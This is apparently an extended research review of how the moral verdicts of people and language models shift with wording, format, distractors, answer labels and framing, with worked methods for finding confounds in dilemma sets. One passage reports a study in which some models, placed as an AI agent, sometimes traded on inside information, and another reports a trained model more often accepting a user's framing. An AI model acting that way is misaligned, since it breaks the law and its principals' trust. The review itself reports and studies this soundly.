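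*A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced the human difference in verdicts between personal and impersonal dilemmas, using stories by Greene and colleagues. The personal stories in the original brain-scanning study were also longer and more severe, so this match doesn't show which feature the models responded to.

### The same dilemma in other words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested models on 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then made 129,156 judgments on the rewritten posts, each blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or giving no verdict. A judgment counted as flipped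 if it differed from the model's most common judgment in three runs on the original post.

| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | Adding that everyone supports the narrator | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story about "the main person" | 24.3% |

The researchers treat the 7.5% as noise because the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the unedited posts, but this comparison overstates the noise. The 4% to 13% is the share of posts on which three answers were not all the same, and three answers are more likely to differ among themselves than one new answer is to differ from the most common of the three. For example, if a model gives the less common of two verdicts 10% of the time, its three answers will not all match 27% of the time, but a new answer will differ from the most common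 of the three only about 12% of the time.

With two possible verdicts, chance alone should produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the reported noise. That range is 1.3% to 2.6% for GPT-4.1, whose actual rate was 7.3%, so surface edits probably changed about one in twenty of its verdicts. DeepSeek V3's actual rate of 8.2% falls within its range of 4.5% to 8.9%. Some of the edits may not have been purely superficial, since one kind deleted a sentence. Two reviewers found that all 100 rewritten posts they checked kept the core conflict, but deleting a sentence can still affect who seems to be at fault.

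The 24.3% effect is much larger, but "point of view" is a doubtful name for its cause. The original posts were already in the first person, and one of the two rewrites kept it while removing the forum's conventions and ending with "Am I at fault?" That version flipped 21.3% of verdicts and the third-person version flipped 27.3%, so most of the effect appeared without any change of person. The models may have responded to the missing forum style, to other differences in the rewritten text, or to the instructions, which the researchers tailored to each format.

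In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

### Asking in a different format

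Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict. They asked for it before the explanation, asked for it after, or put the same instructions in the system prompt, a message that sets up the conversation before the user's text. Verdicts in these formats agreed 67.6% of the time. On unedited posts, moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

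This result is hard to compare with the flip rates in the table because the researchers used a different mix of posts, with 1,200 texts split equally among four verdict categories. Verdicts that blame the other party are the most stable, but they made up only a quarter of this sample, compared with 56% of the models' ordinary verdicts. Agreement would probably be higher on a typical set of posts.

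When the models received only the post, with no instructions, they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% in the verdict-first format. Another model sorted these free-form replies into categories. Human annotators who did the same job agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the fourfold drop. A researcher who derived principles from the structured verdicts would describe the models as much stricter than they are when they answer ordinary messages.

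### Irrelevant stories

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed unrelated short stories and images before moral questions. They used 30 of each, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. One story was about a picnic, for example, and another about a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the rule-following action by more than 30 percentage points on average.

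The story's unpleasantness probably explains only a small part of that drop. Llama's score also fell after pleasant and neutral stories, and the largest average gap between unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was a little over 10 points. The stories averaged 941 characters, while the scenarios had a single sentence of context, so a small model may have lost track of the question. The other small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, were also sensitive to unpleasant stories. GPT-4.1, the only large model, showed no significant effect when it judged other people's behaviour.

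Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reused the stories with stronger models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They selected 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4, then altered them by adding one of the stories, some morally irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. Eight models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of the original and altered versions. The average similarity in meaning between the two lists was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated vignettes.

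These models gave no verdicts, so one that listed the same features but weighed them differently would pass the test. The score averages how closely each feature matches its nearest counterpart in the other list, so it also changes little when a model adds one spurious feature. If nine features match at 0.86 and the tenth's closest match scores 0.60, the average is still 0.83. But a single extra feature, such as COMETH's "armed attacker", is enough to mislead someone deriving principles. The number of features did change significantly in most comparisons, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes could be moral shifts that their measure missed.

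### Loaded wording and relevant context

Moralised wording can change a model's choice even when the facts stay the same. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models allocated medical care between patients, then learned about a patient's wealth, race or caregiving duties in either neutral or moralised words. GPT-5-mini changed its choice nearly every time the wording was moralised. Moralised wording made GPT-5.2 change its choice about twice as often as neutral wording did when the information was about wealth, but hardly more often when it was about caregiving.

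Other additions give a model a reason to change its verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, had GPT-4o add context to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. It spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described suffering vividly, or gave the decision-maker a personal tie to those affected, for example by changing "hostages" to "your family". The researchers averaged over three ways of asking the question and both orders of the answers, which should remove most effects of format. Most of the shifts across 22 models were 5 to 15 points toward breaking the rule.

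The direction is unsurprising, because every addition strengthened or dramatised the case for breaking the rule. When 132 people judged 20 of the scenarios, they moved in the same direction. Personal ties shifted people's choices by 12 points and explicit consequences by 8, whereas most models reacted most strongly to consequences. A rule derived from these models' verdicts might therefore give outcomes more weight than people do.

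### Inaction, or the word "no"?

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger bias toward doing nothing (omission bias). In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", unlike the people, so rephrasing the question could change a model's decision. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?*, it is still unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people to wording and order in general.

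These two biases are easily confused, because declining to act usually means answering "no". One of Lee and colleagues' dilemmas involves an injured deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for your word to put the deer down, and the question is whether you will give it. In the second, the friend will put the deer down unless you stop them, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first and dead in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias.

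Gemma 3 12B gave two "no" answers in 55% of dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18%, Grok 4.3 in 12% and GPT-4o in 6%. But "no" means inaction in every question, so the design can't distinguish a model that favours inaction from one that merely favours the word "no". The rates also depend on which dilemmas the researchers kept. On a random sample from the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave two "no" answers only 8% of the time.

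Asking eight of the models to reason step by step lowered the average rate of answering "no" both times from 30% to 14%. It also raised the rate of answering "yes" both times from 6% to 14%, so part of the bias reversed instead of disappearing. Models favoured the same outcome in both versions 72% of the time with reasoning, up from 64% without it.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of an answer's verdict, label and position, and tests newer models. The estimated label effect for Claude Opus 5 was −0.32 with reasoning turned off and 0.02 at the highest reasoning setting, where zero would mean that labels make no difference. All three effects were close to zero for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Luna still had a verdict effect of 0.32 at low reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

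### The Moral Machine without people

The Moral Machine is a convenient test for models because a program can generate thousands of dilemmas. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" in such dilemmas and compared their preferences with people's. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the labels correlated with the moral attributes in the generated dilemmas. For example, choosing Case 1 meant saving the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 dilemmas about numbers.

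A model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to save the larger group 75% of the time, an AMCE of 0.50, and to prefer old people to young ones, with an AMCE of −0.51. In magnitude, both figures are as large as the 0.49 that Awad and colleagues found for people's preference for the young. Some models nearly always chose the same case. One version of OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of dilemmas. Changing the labels to (A) and (B) reversed almost all of Llama 2 7B's preferences.

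Oh and Demberg corrected the program and tested more models, but the answers still varied with the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a question only 13% of the time. When two groups differed in only one attribute, its answers changed in 16% of comparisons between humans and pets but 70% of those between men and women. This suggests that it does prefer saving humans, while its apparent preferences about sex depend mostly on the prompt. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

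*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 generated dilemmas. The distance between a model's nine AMCEs and people's fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in the model's size. Every model received the same prompt, so the questions cannot explain the differences between models. But models can react differently to the same prompt, and a test with one prompt doesn't show whether the models would rank the same with another.

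Part of the improvement may come from larger models depending less on labels. A small model that chooses by label will show false preferences if the dilemmas are unbalanced and preferences near zero if they are balanced. Either way, its preferences will be far from people's. Takemoto refers readers to the earlier work for details of how the program generates dilemmas, so the imbalance that Oh and Demberg found could matter here too. Such a test also holds the prompt's language fixed, but *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that the same model's Moral Machine preferences varied with the language of the question.

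### Fixing one sensitivity at a time

Reasoning does not reliably make verdicts stable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated their format test on four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, 19.4% of verdicts flipped. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five newer model families with reasoning on and off. Turning it on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 8% to 9% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. It changed the models' stated ethical framework more often than it changed their verdicts, 11% of the time for GPT-5.5. Turning reasoning on could therefore change the principles these models give even when their verdicts stay the same.

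Training can make a model less sensitive to the order of options but more likely to accept the user's framing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral argument. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the user's framing of a situation 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%.

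*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models on altered versions of a published scenario in which an AI agent can trade on inside information. Among the four models that sometimes did so, changing the manager's name or the company's stock ticker had a weak to moderate effect (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), but rewording the sentences had a strong one (above 0.53). The other models never traded in any version. They may have a stable disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise this scenario in training.

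### Does training teach moral content or similar wording?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, asked what models learn from training on moral situations and judgments. They first trained BERT, an older language model, to identify the kind of moral concern in a situation, such as fairness or authority. Situations about the same concern can have little else in common. For example, one of their datasets lists both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" under authority.

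BERT learned its training examples but did much worse on new ones. The researchers then simplified the task to a choice between two categories and increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on new cases did not improve on one dataset and improved only slightly on the other. In classifying sentiment as positive or negative, where similar wording is a better guide to the answer, accuracy kept rising toward 100%.

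Liu and colleagues next trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B to judge situations. For each new situation, they ranked a sample of the training situations by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representation of the new one. In 97% to 99.8% of cases, the model was more likely to give the new situation the judgments paired with the more similar half of the sample. They conclude that the models generalise from resemblance between situations.

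That result may exaggerate the role of resemblance, because common judgments could produce part of the pattern even if similarity played no role. The ranking multiplies similarity by the probability that the model gives a training situation the judgment recorded for it. That probability would tend to be high for a common judgment such as "It's wrong", which the model is also likely to give to any new situation.

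Another of their tests partly avoids this problem. Teaching the models to name the moral concern before answering improved their answers, but in most settings the training examples that best supported those answers were no more likely to involve the same concern as the new situation. The measure is rough, since even in the sentiment task only about half of the supporting examples had the right label. If Liu and colleagues are right, a model trained on trolley verdicts would extend them to stories that resemble trolley stories, whether or not they involved the same moral concern. Their evidence comes from small models that developers have long since replaced.

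## Who decides that a feature is only surface?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted deleting one sentence from a Reddit post as a surface edit. In a post about body image, the deleted sentence gave the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Those details may be what an argument about someone's body is about, so the models did not necessarily overreact to a trivial change. Calling the edit superficial requires a judgment about what matters morally in the post.

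The same difficulty affects the trolley problem. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have argued that research on how people judge such cases gives us reason to distrust the intuition that we may not push the man. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that such arguments dismiss the intuition either because it comes from emotion or evolution, which does not make it wrong, or because it responds to a morally irrelevant feature, and no brain scan can support that claim of irrelevance. Berker makes a similar point about calling moral reactions heuristics, or quick rules of thumb. Psychologists can say that a heuristic causes errors in probability problems because they know the right answers, but in ethics people disagree about what the right answers are.

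For a strict utilitarian, nearly every difference between the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem is a surface feature, because one person dies and five live in both. For someone who thinks we may not use people as tools, what matters most is whether the death is a means, and the pushing is a confound. Three tests might sort features without taking sides: whether the feature changes any fact of the case, whether people disown its influence when they notice it, and whether any defensible moral theory gives it weight.

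### Does the feature change the facts?

McDonald and colleagues used a version of this test to choose studies of framing. They required the positive and negative wordings to have the same expected outcome, and excluded experiments that changed, for example, the number of workers on the track. Switching between "kill the one" and "save the five" passes the test because the same people live and die. Adding physical contact fails because pushing a man and pulling a lever are different acts. Replacing an action with an omission, or an executive with a homeless person, also changes the facts.

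The test therefore counts too few features as surface. Renaming Denise also changes a fact, though nobody thinks her name matters. To count names as surface, a researcher has to say which facts are morally important, which is the judgment the test was supposed to avoid.

It can also be unclear what the facts of a case are. Demaree-Cotton thinks that replacing "John" with "you" changes the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's point-of-view rewrites flipped about a quarter of verdicts. They concede that even rewrites meant to preserve the content can subtly change who seems responsible or how prominent someone's intentions are.

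A speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can be informative. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. In a reference entry, *Framing Effects*, they note that speakers are more likely to mention a research team's success rate when the team is generally impressive than when it has the same record but is generally incompetent. A manager who gives a team more money after hearing about its successes may therefore be responding to a real clue about its quality.

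If listeners treat a speaker's choice of description as a clue, they should stop doing so when they have reason to distrust the speaker. Leong (2018) reports in a conference poster that this happened when speakers and listeners were competing. Speakers no longer chose their descriptions in the usual way, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different descriptions.

In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. They had 597 Americans read a report containing either this wording or the reverse, then choose which sex was naturally better at mathematics. People who were good at spotting such implications in a separate test were more likely to choose the sex that the report had treated as the standard.

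Someone who reads that pulling a lever will "kill" a man may similarly think the narrator is hinting that the act is wrong. That inference would be sensible in ordinary conversation, but in an experiment the researcher has usually assigned the word at random, so it carries no information about the case, though the participant doesn't know that. Sher and McKenzie leave open whether this explains the effect of describing outcomes as lives saved or lost. If it does, participants are less irrational than they look, but the word is still a confound for a researcher who wants a rule about turning trolleys.

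### Do people disown its influence?

Social status is the clearest example of a feature that affects people's choices even though they say it shouldn't. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to save executives over homeless people, but they set the slider for social status to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues think these visitors would be unhappy if a car acted on their choices.

For physical contact and omission, the best evidence comes from Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They had 332 visitors to a website rate 18 pairs of closely matched scenarios. Six pairs varied whether the agent acted or let something happen, six varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and six varied physical contact. When people had rated the two scenarios differently in the expected direction, the researchers showed them both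 and asked why. Some answers fell into more than one of these categories:

| Answer | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that explains the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Was unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story or claimed a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

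Cushman and colleagues report that most people defended the distinction between acting and letting something happen. People could usually name physical contact as the difference between cases, but they were relatively unwilling to endorse physical contact as morally valid.

However, people denied the difference between means and side effects slightly more often than the difference that contact makes. A researcher who removed features in order of how often people deny them would therefore discard the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers defend, before contact. Few people could explain their ratings on the means and side effects pairs, and someone who can't find a reason may conclude that there isn't one.

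Whether people discount an influence also depends on the moral views they already hold. In the mathematics experiment, 71% of participants identified one of the key sentences as having influenced them. The wording changed the share who chose boys by 22 percentage points in this group and by 42 points among everyone else. A second experiment compared groups with no such stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming, and there noticing the sentence no longer reduced its effect. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people resist an implication when they have a stereotype to reject. The experiments tested beliefs about ability rather than moral verdicts, but the result suggests that discounting a feature is partly a moral judgment about it.

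Another approach is to ask people directly what counts. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked 204 people in Britain whether a bystander's death counts against an act and whether saving five people counts in its favour. About a quarter did not agree that the death counts against it. Agreement that saving five counts in favour was 77% in the switch case and a little over 60% in the footbridge case, although both acts save five people. Some participants may have let their overall verdict affect their answer about a single consideration, or they may have misunderstood the question, a possibility Andow raises.

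Replacing "Abigail" with "you" made no detectable difference to these answers, or to those of 199 people in an earlier experiment. This suggests people don't think their own involvement changes what counts morally, even if it changes their verdicts.

### Does any defensible theory give it weight?

No serious moral theory says that an act becomes worse when someone describes it with the word "kill", so this test classifies wording and names correctly. The difficulty is deciding which theories are defensible. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, but utilitarians generally deny it. Psychologists often call the effect of this distinction on verdicts "omission bias", while Cushman and colleagues call it "the action principle". Only "bias" implies that the distinction should not matter.

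Few philosophers would argue that physical contact matters morally in itself. Berker describes a case by Frances Kamm in which a trolley is heading for five people on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but the turntable will then hit a bystander and kill him. Kamm thinks you may push it, even though you would be harming someone at close quarters. Someone could still reply that contact often accompanies things that do matter, such as using a person's body.

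Social status is harder to classify. A utilitarian might favour a doctor because of the patients the doctor would treat, but would find it harder to justify favouring an executive. Anyone who thinks all lives have equal worth will probably reject both preferences.

The table applies the three tests to all five features. A "yes" supports calling the feature a surface feature.

| Feature | Leaves the facts unchanged? | Do people disown it? | Do all defensible theories ignore it? |
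|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill" or "save" | Yes, unless the word implies something | Unclear | Yes |
| "You" or a stranger | Disputed | Probably | Mostly |
| Physical contact | No | Some do | Mostly |
| Action or omission | No | Rarely | No |
| Social status | No | Often | Disputed |

The "unclear" for wording reflects studies in which the same people judged both versions. McDonald and colleagues found that participants' answers still differed on average between the two versions, but participants may not have noticed that the versions were equivalent.

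McDonald and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, on which psychology can show moral judgments to be unreliable to the extent that they respond to factors that "both sides of the debate agree are morally irrelevant". This seems the most workable version of the third test, because two people who disagree about omissions can still agree that a vignette's use of the word "kill" is morally irrelevant. Under this standard, a feature can be a surface feature in one dispute and a moral consideration in another.

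### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, uses framing effects to challenge moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any supporting argument. He argues that intuitions need support from other beliefs if they arise in circumstances where they are unreliable and we ought to know this. He also argues that framing effects make intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and that we ought to know they do. If he is right, people's verdicts on vignettes are poor evidence for moral principles unless something else supports the verdicts.

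Demaree-Cotton accepts the general principle but asks how many verdicts change. Sinnott-Armstrong gives a 45% chance of error as an example of one that is too high. Across Demaree-Cotton's 30 effects, an average of about 80% of verdicts stayed the same, and the figure fell below 70% for only four effects. She doubts all four. Three come from the small five-case experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, and the other replaced "Jim" with "you".

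Her figure depends only slightly on what counts as a frame. Leaving out all four comparisons between "you" and a stranger raises the average from 80% to 81%, and also leaving out the five-case experiment raises it to 84%. Her decision to exclude studies that asked for a choice instead of a moral judgment may matter more. It removed the disease problem. In the original experiment on that problem, 72% of people favoured a programme when it was described by the lives it would save, and 22% favoured the same programme when it was described by deaths.

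The share of verdicts that depend on the frame also differs from the error rate. If a question has a right answer and someone would answer "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other, one of the two answers is correct. If the wordings are equally common, framing that changes 20% of verdicts therefore accounts for only a 10% error rate. To produce a 45% error rate by itself, framing would have to change 90% of verdicts.

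However, the other 80% of verdicts could be consistently wrong. Someone might condemn the push under every wording, but only because it involves contact. If contact doesn't matter morally, that person's reason is mistaken, and no test of framing would reveal that.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that Demaree-Cotton missed many published studies and that a difference between two groups does not show how likely any one person is to change their verdict. The second objection is sound, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group difference. But their own pooled effect is about 20 percentage points around the midpoint, or 9 after correction for publication bias, which is no larger than hers. Their conclusion that intuitions are less reliable than she suggests therefore rests mainly on their objections to her method. They add that how much unreliability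 is acceptable depends on the stakes.

Real situations may also combine several frames. If three independent influences could each change 20% of verdicts, only 0.8³, or 51%, would be unaffected by any of them. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself, but knew of no research on how frames combine. She also expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions, because studies outside ethics find weaker effects when people hold strong views. Researchers, by contrast, often choose dilemmas because people find them difficult.

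### Describing a bias and stating a reason

Even a rule that predicts verdicts accurately may not be the reason for them. Cushman and Young (2011) point out that people's judgments can fit a philosophical principle even if they didn't reason from it. Cushman and Greene (2011) call a principle explicit only if people can put it into words and use it in conscious reasoning, and they note that people's judgments sometimes match principles they are not explicitly aware of. For example, the distinction between means and side effects describes a reliable difference in people's ratings, but only about a third of their explanations accounted for those ratings.

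A rule's wording can leave it unclear whether the rule describes people's judgments or says what is right. "People are less likely to approve of a killing that involves bodily force" describes judgments, and experiments can confirm it. "A killing is worse if it involves bodily force" is a moral claim and needs an argument that the force matters. Similarly, Moral Machine visitors tended to save executives over homeless people, but many of them rejected the rule that cars should do so. A model of people's verdicts would be less accurate if it left out the effect of the word "kill", but a hospital would be making a mistake if it built that effect into its code of ethics.

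Asking people for their reasons does not always show whether a principle produced their verdicts. A large majority of people explain their different verdicts on acts and omissions by saying that active harm is worse, but Cushman, Murray and colleagues (2011) note that these people may be rationalising intuitive judgments after the fact. If so, they accept the distinction and it describes their verdicts, but it did not produce them. It could still be a good moral principle, since a person can arrive at a sound view before finding the argument for it.

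Confusing a description with a reason can cause errors in both directions. The voting system for cars that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed would act on the average of people's choices, including a preference for sparing high-status people, whether or not they endorse it. A utilitarian developer who removed all "omission bias" from a chatbot's training data would discard a distinction that most people defend. Inverse Constitutional AI makes the confusion especially easy because it writes its descriptions as instructions. "Choose the longer answer" may accurately describe what annotators did, but putting it in a chatbot's constitution tells the chatbot that longer answers are better.

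## How can a confound be found and removed?

Once researchers have decided which features should not matter, they can check whether an induced rule depends on them. The check is mostly counting and needs no new participants.

The invented battery below has twelve stories in four families, and the stories in each family share a setting. In every story, one person dies so that several can live. Participants judge the stories in random order. A researcher reads the results and proposes that people reject using a death as a means.

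| Story | The death is | Question says | Words | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley 1 | a side effect | "save" | 110 | 78% |
| Trolley 2 | a side effect | "save" | 135 | 72% |
| Trolley 3 | a means | "kill" | 130 | 36% |
| Hospital 1 | a side effect | "kill" | 125 | 47% |
| Hospital 2 | a side effect | "kill" | 140 | 55% |
| Hospital 3 | a means | "kill" | 145 | 30% |
| Boat 1 | a side effect | "save" | 105 | 70% |
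| Boat 2 | a means | "kill" | 120 | 42% |
| Boat 3 | a means | "kill" | 150 | 38% |
| Fire 1 | a side effect | "save" | 115 | 76% |
| Fire 2 | a means | "kill" | 140 | 34% |
| Fire 3 | a means | "kill" | 155 | 54% |

Approval averages 66% when the death is a side effect and 39% when it is a means. The proposed rule matches the majority verdict on ten of the twelve stories.

### Count the combinations

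The first step is to tabulate every feature against every other, including features that nobody expects to matter, such as who wrote the story. Here the role of the death and the wording of the question go together:

| | "kill" | "save" |
|---|---|---|
| Death is a means | 6 | 0 |
| Death is a side effect | 2 | 4 |

One cell of the two-feature table is empty because no story involves saving people by means of a death, so the data don't show how people would answer one. A routine check would miss this, since the correlation between the two features is 0.71, which gives a variance inflation factor of 2. Three-feature tables are also worth making, because a combination of three features can be missing even when every pair of features occurs in all four combinations.

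### Fit a baseline that ignores the moral content

The second step is to see how well surface features alone predict the verdicts. A rule that rejects the act whenever the question contains "kill" also matches ten of the twelve majority verdicts. Rejecting every story longer than 118 words matches nine, though only because someone picked the cut-off after seeing the answers. Position can be left out here because the order was random. In a larger battery, the baseline would be a small statistical model given only word counts, length and position.

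The percentages allow a finer comparison. Each story's approval can be predicted from the average approval of the other stories of its kind. These predictions are off by 9.7 points on average when stories are grouped by the role of the death, and by 7.0 when they are grouped by the word in the question. The word therefore predicts approval better than the moral rule does. That doesn't show that people responded to the word, but the rule's accuracy is no longer evidence for the rule.

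### Go through the stories one by one

McGuire and colleagues found the fault in Greene's battery by analysing it dilemma by dilemma. In the invented battery, the gap stays between 25 and 31 points whichever story the researcher leaves out, so no single story causes it. Leaving out one story at a time can't detect the problem with "kill", because that problem runs through the whole set.

Reading the stories that the rule gets wrong is more useful. Most people approved in Fire 3, although the death is a means. If the story mentions that the victim started the fire, readers may have thought he deserved less protection, and the researcher has found a feature missing from the table. In very large datasets, groups of similar errors are more reliable evidence than single ones.

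### Hold out a whole family

A random test set, such as the 20% of Moral Machine choices on which Agrawal and colleagues tested their models, leaves cases very similar to each test case in the training data. Holding out all the stories with one setting removes those similar cases from training.

If the researcher leaves out the hospital stories, the means/side-effect rule based on the other nine predicts 74% approval for a side effect and 41% for a means. Actual approval for the two hospital side effects is 47% and 55%. Across the three hospital stories, the rule is off by 19 points on average, about twice its earlier error, while the baseline that looks only for "kill" is off by 10. The two rules make the same predictions on the other nine stories, because every death as a means appears with "kill" and every side effect with "save". Their predictions differ only on the hospital stories,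 which a random split would have scattered among the others.

A failure on a held-out family does not show what caused it. For example, people may simply expect more of doctors. Sauter and Schirmer avoided trolley and lifeboat problems because discussions of them are probably in language models' training text. When the system under test is a language model, a researcher can keep these problems out of the data used to fit a rule, but cannot remove them from a model that has already been trained on them.

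### Inspect the discordant cases

The rule about means and the rule about "kill" disagree on only two stories, Hospital 1 and Hospital 2, which come from the same family. Most people rejected the act in the first story and approved of the act in the second, so each rule correctly predicts one of the two judgments. These results cancel out, so the battery gives the researcher no reason to prefer either rule.

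The researcher needs stories for the empty cell, all of which would be discordant, or a second version of the existing ones.

### Repairing the battery

The cheapest repair is to ask about each story in several wordings. Suppose the researcher writes a "kill" and a "save" question for all twelve stories and gives each to a random half of a new sample, with these results:

| | "kill" | "save" | Difference |
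|---|---|---|---|
| Death is a means | 39% | 51% | 12 points |
| Death is a side effect | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Difference | 19 points | 19 points | |

The role of the death makes a difference of 19 points and the wording a difference of 12, so the rule was largely right even though the surface baseline had beaten it. The original gap of 27 points was too large because "kill" appeared in all the stories about means but in only a third of the others. That imbalance added two thirds of 12, or 8 points.

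In a crossed design, every value of one feature occurs with every value of the others. Pairs of cases that differ in one feature are a smaller version of this design. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used a crossed design to check claims that researchers had found "moral" components inside language models. The prompts behind such claims tend to end in a phrase like "is morally". Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a moral standard, in another standard such as prudence or good manners, or in a plain description, and showed each pair with and without the word "morally". Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 were kept. Most of the internal features that had looked moral responded much more to the word "morally" than to the phrase's content. Components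 also looked more specifically moral when tested on the same pairs used to find them, which is another reason to test on separate cases.

Order can also be a confound. Researchers can randomise the order of the stories for each person and analyse each person's first answer separately. With language models, they should also balance the position of the answer options. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of social pressure on models, made option A the expected answer in half of its 2,000 moral questions and option B in the other half.

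### Forty-six dilemmas, rewritten

A 2014 revision of Moore, Clark and Kane's battery made many of these repairs. It dropped one of the 24 stories, whose plot needed unlikely acrobatics, leaving 23 stories in two versions each, or 46 dilemmas. It also cut the average length from about 169 words to 130 for the personal versions and 135 for the impersonal ones, and made the first three sentences nearly identical within each pair.

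They also moved "kill" and "save" from the questions to the paragraph that describes the proposed act, so every reader sees both words. In one story, a damaged helicopter will crash unless someone lightens it. The old question asked whether it was appropriate to kill an injured patient to save everyone else on board. The new one asks about throwing the patient out to keep the others in the air.

Four stories originally contained details that might turn readers against the victim. In one, you inspect a nuclear plant you suspect of breaking safety rules, and the man you could push into the overheating fuel rods is its foreman. The revisers deleted the suspicion, so he is now an arbitrary victim like the others. They removed the promise that "nobody will ever find out" from two stories because the other stories did not include it. They also left out all dilemmas about stealing or lying, which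 might seem milder next to killings.

The biggest change was to the composition of the set. In the old battery, the death was a means in every personal dilemma. The revisers rewrote some of the plots so that it is a side effect in seven:

| | Death is a means | Death is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 16 | 7 |
| Impersonal | 12 | 11 |

The correlation between the two features falls from 0.58 to 0.18, and the empty cell is now filled. The set also varies whether your own life is at stake and whether the victim would have died anyway. Four yes-or-no features make 16 combinations, and the revisers could not fill them equally. The seven personal dilemmas with a side effect have to cover four of these combinations, so at least one of the four has only one story.

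To test the set, they asked 43 students in Spain how willing they would be to do each act, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). All four features mattered:

| Feature | Less willing | More willing |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm happens | Personal: 4.07 | Impersonal: 4.72 |
| Would the victim have died anyway? | No: 4.15 | Yes: 4.63 |
| Role of the death | Means: 4.24 | Side effect: 4.55 |
| Is your own life at stake? | No: 4.28 | Yes: 4.51 |

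The features also interacted. Personal harm lowered willingness by 0.85 when the death was a means and by 0.45 when it was a side effect. This result falls between those of Greene and colleagues and McHugh and colleagues, and does not settle how the two features combine.

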